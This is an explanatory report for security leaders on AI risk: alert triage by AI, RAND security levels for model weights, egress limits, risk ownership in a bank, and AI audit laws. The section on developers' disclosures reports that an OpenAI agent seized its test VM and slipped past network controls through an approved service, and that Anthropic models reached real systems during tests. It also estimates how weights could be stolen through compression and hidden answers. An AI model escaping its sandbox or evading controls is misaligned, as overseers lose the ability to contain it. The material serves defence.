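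Aaron Bugal of Sophos, a security company, also favours reversible precautions, such as stopping a user from opening new sessions while analysts investigate. He told PCQuest that automated functions review and close more than half of the cases in Sophos's managed service. The article gives no rate of missed attacks. Bugal wants a person to be able to interrupt any response that could affect essential systems, and advises companies to review the AI's decisions especially carefully in the first 90 to 180 days.

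A SOC can use that period to decide which kinds of alert the AI may close. It might start with one frequent, harmless kind, such as successful sign-ins from inside the office, and have people handle alerts about administrator rights. The ALERT-BENCH results suggest that none of the five common designs should close alerts unchecked, and that AIDA should do so only for kinds of alert that the SOC has tested on its own logs.

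Permission to close alerts should apply only to the model that passed the SOC's tests. In the 300-alert test, AIDA caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts when it ran on Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model. The same design caught five when it ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size. When a supplier replaces the model, the SOC should go back to having people check every closure until the new model has passed the same tests.

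## How far a company can protect model weights and training infrastructure

Reopening a wrongly closed alert doesn't let a SOC take back model weights that someone has already copied. The original files stay in place, so nothing appears to be missing, and the stolen copy keeps working after the company changes every password.

Weights also cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief pays only the running cost and can use the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

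Model weights are harder to lock away than most secrets of similar value, because every machine that runs the model for customers needs them in memory and researchers need them for experiments. A company therefore has many copies to protect. According to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, some developers' researchers still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this is likely to become rarer.

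The defender's main advantage is that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which are hard to move unnoticed. The methods used to train the model are much harder to guard, because an engineer can give some of them away in a short conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out. A developer could therefore lose its lead even if nobody steals its weights.

Few companies need to keep model weights secret. The pump manufacturer rents its model and doesn't hold the weights. A company that runs a model whose weights are already public has no reason to keep them secret, but it still has to prevent tampering.

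### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers a system at each level should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
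|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor sign-in, least privilege, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, hardware security keys, outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
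| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, output limits enforced by hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware, rules like those for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels are useful because a CISO who uses them has to specify which attackers the weights are secure against. SL2, for example, leaves out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. RAND doesn't offer the levels as a compliance standard.

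A company can't make up for a gap in one area of security by spending more in another. However well it encrypts its weights, a thief can still steal an unencrypted copy left on a forgotten test server.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels and disagreed most about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The most disputed measures were those that would slow researchers down. States keep their best methods secret, so public evidence can't easily settle the argument. RAND warns that a count of known attacks would understate the danger.

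### Who and what can reach the weights

The simplest protection is to let fewer people and programs reach the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces can narrow the disagreement, because a researcher testing a model usually needs only its answers. She can submit a job to a program that runs the model and returns the results without giving her access to the weights.

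Occasionally someone needs the files. With two-person authorisation, an engineer signs in with a physical key and states a reason, a colleague approves the request, and access expires after a set time. This is segregation of duties applied to a file instead of a payment, and as with payments, the control is weak if the colleague approves every request out of habit.

The interface then becomes a target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force, proposes keeping weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only tested and signed code. An attacker may still be able to combine operations that are harmless separately. If a diagnostic tool is allowed to read one small slice of the weights, someone could run it thousands of times and assemble the slices. According to the draft, current chips have no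 mechanism to prevent such combinations.

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured the technique as a next step, although in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use with AI models. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, relied on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and chip makers didn't claim that their protections could withstand physical attacks.

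AI developers depend on chip makers for new hardware security features, which take years to design. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to press suppliers for these features while the next chips are still being designed. They also want tamper protection on the chips, and shielded racks to block the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, which a well-equipped spy can read from a distance.

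Supplier checks cover everything that comes into the building. The company keeps a list of critical parts and their makers, inspects deliveries for counterfeits and signs of tampering, and passes its requirements on to its suppliers' suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues would treat training data the same way and hold it in a separate area until software and a person have checked it. But they concede that nobody can yet reliably detect material planted by a skilled attacker, so this check is much weaker than inspecting a circuit board.

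An insider-threat programme covers the people who remain. The draft sorts staff into five levels by what they can access, with basic background checks at the lowest level. At the highest, staff and their referees are interviewed, and staff accept close monitoring and restrictions after they leave. Only top-level staff may enter the most sensitive rooms unescorted, and they must do so in pairs.

### Twelve days or three years

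Egress control limits how much data can leave a network, where it can go and how fast. It is the only protection that works better when the weights are larger.

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has one terabyte of weights. A thief copying them out at one megabyte a second would need about 12 days. At 10 kilobytes a second, the theft would take about three years, and by then someone would probably have noticed it or the model would be out of date.

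A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Companies compress models too, but they need the result to run quickly. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used. Its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

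Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression of weights stored in 16 bits, though by their own figures it is closer to 14-fold. The trillion-parameter model in the example uses only eight bits per parameter, so the same method would shrink it about sevenfold.

| Size of the stolen copy | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte (8 bits per parameter) | 12 days | 3 years |
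| 144 gigabytes (1.15 bits) | 40 hours | 5½ months |
| 12.5 gigabytes (0.1 bits, untested) | 3½ hours | 2 weeks |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues found signs that large models compress better than small ones, and suggest that 0.1 bits may be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters. But they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. A model with seven billion parameters did worse than the small one, dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, though it got much less retraining.

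Parallel channels shorten the theft further. If ten machines can each send 10 kilobytes a second, it takes about four months instead of three years, or 17 days for the 144-gigabyte copy. The company therefore has to cap the total data leaving the protected area as well as the rate of each connection.

A cap also has to let through the answers that customers receive. Brown and colleagues consider an intruder who already controls the machines that serve a model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to his own accounts. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, up to 200,000 such accounts, and that stolen data can make up a tenth of what each account receives. These assumptions give the following times for extracting the weights.

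| What each account receives in a day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same, plus half an hour of speech | 6 days | 4½ hours |

The text-only case comes to about seven kilobytes a second, close to the slower rate in the first example. So even a strict cap, set just high enough for legitimate customers, could let a thief copy out the weights in months. The stolen model would lose some quality, because 32-fold compression leaves half a bit per parameter, and at 0.58 bits the small model's score fell to 48.4%.

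These times are rough estimates because Brown and colleagues assume a fixed 0.1% chance of detection each day, however active the thief is. On that assumption, a six-month theft would go unnoticed 83% of the time. In practice, 200,000 accounts controlled by one person would probably attract attention sooner, at least from the billing department.

The second table also suggests an easy improvement, which is to use separate machines to turn the model's text into speech and images. The machines that hold the language model's weights then only need to send text, so the company can set a much lower limit on the data leaving them.

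Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. A hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made was more useful. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second. It survived some further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. Investigators could use the watermark to identify which data centre a stolen copy came from, though it doesn't prevent theft.

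RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them an extremely useful safeguard that wouldn't much affect legitimate use, and others thought them both ineffective and harmful. The arithmetic supports a position in between. A limit slows the transfer of stolen weights, but that helps only if the SOC is looking for the transfer and somebody has the authority to cut the connection. Network limits also don't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, which is why higher security levels require searches for unauthorised devices.

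Egress limits give small models almost no protection. If the bank's fraud filter takes up 100 megabytes, an attacker can copy it out in under three hours at 10 kilobytes a second, so the bank has to rely on restricting access to the file.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they have done

Developers don't publicly state which RAND level they have reached, according to the FAR.AI talk. Most of what they do publish about their work is self-reported.

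In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had implemented its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard. These levels are Anthropic's own and don't match RAND's number for number. It had added more than 100 controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights, a list of approved programs for staff computers, and signed code changes. It required the outside companies that host its models to have equivalent protections. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of its staff, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% it had planned.

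The ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies, basic insiders and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups. It excludes all other attacks by states, sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. ASL-3 is closest to RAND's SL3 in the attackers it covers, though it falls short on the more capable insiders.

Anthropic had also introduced egress limits, which it described as "preliminary" when it announced the standard. It expected eventually to make them low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. Setting the limits had already been useful because it required Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

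Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a larger effort that began in April. After concluding that its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It says it has since reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The post doesn't give the number of accounts that still have access, or the amount of data that leaves through exceptions to the block.

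The post followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had got into real computer systems in three incidents during tests by outside evaluators. Anthropic says its internal security played no part, because an evaluator had left an internet connection open by mistake. US Representative Casar's office points out in a letter that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began to review its records only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The delay concerns the monitoring of tests and doesn't show that a thief could take the weights. But egress limits work by giving the defender time to detect a theft, so a company that can take three months to detect an incident needs very low limits.

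OpenAI's redesign came after the Hugging Face breach. In its August report, OpenAI says it is restricting outbound connections from its research network to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk code must run inside virtual machines, simulated computers that separate it from the physical machine. Separate network controls apply to that code at the sandbox and across the whole cluster, so that a failure in one shouldn't compromise the other.

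The July attack shows why OpenAI needs both the virtual machines and the network layers. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its test environment. When it tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then bypassed them through the shared software service. Because that service was an approved route, a stronger virtual machine or a second firewall would not necessarily have closed it.

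OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing such services and will regularly have its own models attack the network to look for weaknesses. Much of this was still under way in August. OpenAI designed the changes mainly to contain its agents, but a thief inside the research network would face the same restrictions when trying to send weights out.

All of these accounts would be more convincing with results from an outside test. For example, a hired team could start with an ordinary engineer's access and try to steal a dummy file as large as the weights. The developer could publish how far the team got and how long the SOC took to notice, without revealing how the defences work.

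### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk to adequately protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, under which they specify which attackers their security should stop.

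California's SB 53, signed in 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders.

Neither law requires developers to meet a particular RAND security level. A developer that openly plans to defend only against criminals and ordinary insiders may therefore comply with both, depending on what European regulators consider adequate for its models.

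### Whether a company can keep out a state

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

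Those who think companies can reach this level of security through investment can cite later work, some of it from RAND. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a data centre divided into strictly separate parts, some connected by devices that let data through in only one direction. It concludes that a company could build one today with proven technology. Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but this doesn't commit either company to it.

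The protections in both documents would also restrict a company's work. RAND's data centre has limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials, not for general use. In the SL5 draft, the network has no outside connections, and each weight enclave has to fit inside one building. Staff would use encrypted disks to carry any transfer above the egress limit between buildings. A company that trains one model across several sites might have to exchange results once a day by courier, and the SL5 draft acknowledges that such training may prove infeasible.

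A chatbot with millions of users can't run on a network without outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues instead consider a laboratory whose models do most of their valuable work inside the company, carrying out AI research. It could keep its newest model on an isolated network and sell access to an older one. Researchers would still lose time whenever they wanted to install new software or bring in data, and a competitor that skipped these precautions would move faster.

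Money can't solve the personnel problem either. A state can recruit an employee, threaten her family or have its own candidate apply for a job. A private employer can interview referees, but it can't consult intelligence files or run all the checks a government makes before granting a security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the best approximation a private company can manage, and leave open whether it is enough. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

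The case for government help is therefore strongest on vetting and on intelligence about attackers, and weakest on buildings and networks, which a rich company can pay for without help. Even with government help, research would slow down. A company could probably reach SL4, and perhaps approach SL5, for one isolated model with a small staff. It is much less likely to do so for a model that is updated every few weeks, served to the public and worked on by hundreds of researchers.

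A CISO can ask management to choose a security level for each model before training starts, while the company can still change the building, the chips and the staffing. If management wants a model to be secure against state attackers and also on sale to the public next spring, the CISO should say in writing that the company can't currently promise both.

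## Who should own AI risk in an organisation

Owning a risk means deciding how much of it the company will take and answering for the result. If the CISO warns that the company can't secure a model against a state, management may decide to sell it anyway. Somebody then has to accept that risk for the company, and somebody must be able to withdraw the model if the warning proves right. The bank with the customer-service assistant faces the same decisions on a smaller scale.

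### Four possible owners

The case for the CISO is mostly practical. Her team already collects the logs, triages alerts at night and deals with every department. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) concludes that "the AI mission belongs to the CISO", because security leaders combine technical depth with experience of managing risk across the company. IANS sells research and advice to CISOs, who are likely to welcome that conclusion. The report also concedes that bias, transparency and regulation take AI governance well beyond security. And a CISO may be too cautious an owner, since she takes the blame for a leak but gets little credit when an AI assistant helps customers.

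The head of customer service has the qualifications the CISO lacks. His department gains from the assistant, and he knows what a wrong answer does to a customer. He can also weigh the damage from a leak against the damage from closing the service, which the CISO can only guess at. Companies already do this with payments, where the finance director usually owns the rules. But he may underrate the risk of a leak, because he sees the assistant's benefits every day and a leak may never happen.

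A separate AI officer or committee could look at all of the company's AI together. If the bank runs 30 AI systems in 11 departments, one office can keep the inventory and hold a lending model and a chatbot to the same standard. It can also bring in lawyers who know about discrimination, which the CISO and the head of customer service may not be trained to spot. TechTarget's *From security to trust* reports that some companies are exploring posts such as AI risk officer and model auditor. But each member of a committee may assume that another is responsible. A new AI office may also start building a second security programme, which people who favour extending the existing one warn against.

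The research and advisory firm Gartner recommends that the CISO lead on the cybersecurity of AI (Hollis, 2025, *FAQs Evolving Insights on AI Risk and Governance for CISOs*). The CISO should also influence the company's wider AI governance, but should not lead it or bear sole responsibility for it. At the bank, the CISO would set the rules for the assistant's access and logs, and advise on matters such as whether it treats customers fairly.

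Deloitte similarly recommends that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and someone who oversees the risk, with one person accountable for the outcome. It also recommends a map of decision rights that shows who can approve or pause a system and whom they should consult or inform.

Splitting ownership works only if the other owners do their part. Alicia Booker-Carney, writing about suppliers in the same Gartner collection as Hollis, warns that risks get missed because business owners expect the security team to handle them. The boundary between owners is also hard to draw. If the assistant shows one customer another's transactions, an attacker may have tricked it, or it may have confused two people with the same name. The second arguably isn't a security problem, but when the alert arrives, nobody knows which one happened.

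### What CISOs say they are responsible for

Most CISOs already seem to be responsible for some AI risk. TechTarget cites a HackerOne survey in which 84% of CISOs managed AI security. HackerOne's *AI Security vs. AI Safety* describes its 2025 result more broadly, as responsibility for both security and safety, so it covers harmful answers as well as attacks. Splunk's *The CISO Report* gives an even higher figure, but for a wider set of responsibilities.

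| Survey | Who answered | Finding | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 662 senior technology leaders, at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | 49% have a CISO role, up from 31% in 2023 | Advice |
| HackerOne | More than 400 CISOs in 13 industries | 84% manage AI security | Security testing |
| Splunk | 650 CISOs | 96% oversee AI governance and risk | SIEM software |
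| IANS | Security executives, number not given | Half of organisations have an AI governance committee | Research and advice |

Verbs such as "manage" and "oversee" could mean anything from switching a system off to attending a monthly meeting. Having the duty also does not guarantee that a CISO carries it out. Only a third of the CISOs in HackerOne's survey tested their AI by attacking it. Williams (2026), in *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap*, reports that 89% of organisations in a later HackerOne survey of more than 300 security leaders lacked comprehensive testing for AI systems.

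Deloitte's figure implies that about half of these very large organisations have no CISO role. Some will have a head of security under another title, but the rest would have to create the post before making a CISO the owner of AI risk.

These figures also don't show whether companies have fewer leaks when the CISO owns the risk. It would help to ask the CISO and the head of customer service at the same company, separately, who can switch the assistant off tonight. If each names the other, no one owns the risk, even if the company's policy assigns it to someone.

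### An alert at 3 a.m.

At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the bank's SIEM raises an alert. In the past ten minutes, the assistant has opened a second customer's record in 40 conversations. The account system should refuse such requests. Perhaps someone has bypassed the check, or perhaps an update has made the assistant open both holders' records for every joint account, which may be harmless.

The night analyst can disconnect the assistant from the account system, but customers who had lost a card would then have to ring the telephone staff.

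| Decision | CISO as owner | Head of customer service as owner | AI officer or committee as owner | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop the assistant | The analyst, on the CISO's standing authority | The head of customer service or his deputy on call | The AI officer, or the analyst under a rule the committee wrote earlier | The analyst may disconnect it from the account system, and the head of customer service decides on anything more |
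| Whom the analyst must tell | The CISO and the head of customer service | The head of customer service and the CISO | The AI officer or committee chair, and both of the others | The CISO and the head of customer service |
| Who decides on the restart | The CISO | The head of customer service | The AI officer or committee | The head of customer service, after the CISO confirms that the leak has stopped |
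| Who accepts the remaining risk | The CISO | The head of customer service | The AI officer, or the committee as a whole | The head of customer service, up to a limit set by the board |

The assistant is opening four records a minute. If the analyst disconnects it at 3.05, it will have opened another 20. If the analyst first has to wake the head of customer service, who agrees at 3.45, it will have opened another 180. If the decision has to wait for a committee that meets at nine, the assistant will have opened another 1,440 by the time the meeting starts.

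A sensible owner would therefore give the analyst permission in advance to disconnect the assistant. If nine in ten of these alerts turn out to be false alarms involving joint accounts, the bank disconnects the assistant ten times to stop one leak. Each disconnection makes telephone queues somewhat longer, which matters little at 3 a.m. but may matter more at noon on a Monday. The rule for busy hours could be that the analyst rings the duty manager first and disconnects the assistant if nobody answers within five minutes.

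Whoever owns the risk, the analyst also has to tell the call-centre manager, whose staff will get the calls, and the supplier, whose records may show what the model received. A lawyer has to work out whether the bank must notify customers and regulators, and how soon.

The four answers differ more over the restart. By eight o'clock, the engineers think they have repaired the check, and the telephone queue is an hour long. The head of customer service wants the assistant back. The CISO, who won't be blamed for the queue, would like another day of tests. If either decides alone, the bank is likely to restart the assistant too early or too late. Under the split, one person can stop the assistant, but restarting it takes two. The CISO first confirms that test conversations no longer open a second record, and the head of customer service then decides whether to reconnect it.

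Even after the repair, a customer may find another way to mislead the model. The head of customer service is the best person to accept that risk, because he can give up some of the assistant's benefits to reduce it, for example by removing its access to transactions. But a serious leak would hurt the whole bank, so there should be a limit to the risk he can accept, just as there is a limit to the purchases a manager can approve. He might accept a risk that could expose a few customers' records, but refer one that could expose every customer's to the chief executive or the board.

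A small company may have nobody on duty when the alert arrives. In the same collection as Hollis, Niyati Daftary suggests that companies with fewer than 1,000 employees start with one to three security specialists. Staffing one seat round the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, before holidays. Such a company will probably hire an outside SOC, and its contract should let the provider's analyst disconnect the agent without calling anyone first, because records could be lost while the provider tries to reach the customer.

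### Blame without control

Many CISOs object that owning AI risk would make them responsible for systems they can't stop, without extra money to monitor them. TechTarget gives this objection some support, reporting that companies often expect CISOs to take on AI security without additional budget or staff, and that it isn't always clear who owns the response when an AI system fails.

A CISO who needs permission from the head of customer service to disconnect the assistant is only an adviser. Steve Katz's complaint about reporting to the chief information officer, who can fire the CISO, applies here too. Managers could reply that no executive controls everything she answers for, since a finance director answers for the accounts although hundreds of people enter the figures. But a finance director can usually refuse a payment.

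Giving the CISO authority to pause an AI system has little downside. Managers who fear that this gives the security team a veto over the business can limit that authority. For example, the CISO's pause could lapse after 24 hours unless the chief executive extends it. The CISO would then have time to investigate but couldn't close a profitable service just because she disliked it.

Funding is a harder problem, because monitoring the assistant properly may take another analyst and more log storage. If management won't pay for them, the CISO can still run a smaller programme, but management should sign a statement of what it has left unmonitored. If a company refuses both to pay and to sign, the objection is correct for that company, and the risk belongs to whoever refused.

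A timed shutdown drill will show whether the CISO's authority works in practice. Deloitte recommends regular exercises like this and suggests measuring, among other things, how long it takes to revoke an agent's access and what share of agents have a named owner. If the analyst spends the first half-hour looking for someone authorised to order the shutdown, the decision-rights map needs correcting.

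### The case against SolarWinds and its CISO

A CISO may also worry that a regulator will sue her personally. In the best-known example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. SolarWinds had disclosed a major cyberattack in 2020. According to Jones Day's *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025), the lawsuit alarmed people in similar jobs.

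In July 2024 the court dismissed most of the SEC's allegations. It let a narrow set of fraud claims about certain cybersecurity disclosures go ahead against Brown (Parker Poe, *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action*, 2025). A year later, the parties told the court they had reached a settlement.

On 20 November 2025, the SEC moved to drop its case against SolarWinds and Brown "with prejudice", so it can't bring the same claims again. The court approved the request, according to *Defendant Name*, an entry in NYU's database of enforcement cases. SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees, according to *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds*, by the law firm Freshfields. Freshfields finds the reversal striking because the SEC had earlier indicated that it would go to trial. The SEC's new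 enforcement director signed the filing herself, which is highly unusual.

The dismissal should give other CISOs only limited comfort, because no court decided whether the remaining claims against Brown were true. The SEC wrote in its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), that it dismissed the case at its own discretion and that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Jones Day thinks the SEC may be changing its approach to such cases, but a later commission could change it back.

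The July 2024 ruling is a better guide to the risk. The surviving claims concerned statements about security, so a CISO is probably in most danger when the company's public statements contradict what she knows. The bank's CISO would be taking that risk if, a week after the 3 a.m. alert, she assured customers that the assistant could never open another person's record.

Industry leaders feared that the case would discourage CISOs from documenting weaknesses, because the SEC could use honest internal assessments against them, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. A memo about the assistant's weaknesses can hurt the CISO if the company tells the public the opposite, but having no memo is probably worse, because she can't show that she warned anybody and the head of customer service can say that he never accepted the risk.

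### Outside audits of AI developers

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk. The Act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

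The auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has named senior staff to run them and given those staff enough authority. This directly addresses the CISOs' objection, because an auditor who finds a named executive with no authority to stop a model should report it.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with trade secrets and other sensitive details removed. The fines are small for companies of this size. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold, and $3 million for later violations.

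Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, but the definition is narrow. Stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury, or if the incident meets another part of the definition. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

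While Illinois legislators were considering a bill to regulate powerful AI models, one critic complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then added rules on who may audit, but TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The governor signed the Act in July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

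The administration preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agrees to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method.

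| | Illinois Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Law, with fines | Voluntary |
| Who may audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, with no definition |
| Date for the auditor | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Who receives the findings | The public and the state, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |

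Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise under the accord with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expects to do well. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord allows this. The Illinois Act only partly fixes the problem, because it isn't clear that a firm a developer has paid for consulting in the past has a "financial interest" in that developer.

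On 3 December, the companies and the administration set dates for the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. The companies also "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January. A federal task force that Trump announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of the announcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

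The bank may one day receive such an audit report from the supplier of its assistant's model. Its CISO should check who did the audit, what the auditor examined and what the developer excluded. Even a thorough report wouldn't show whether the assistant can open two customers' records in one conversation, because the bank itself connected the assistant to the account system.
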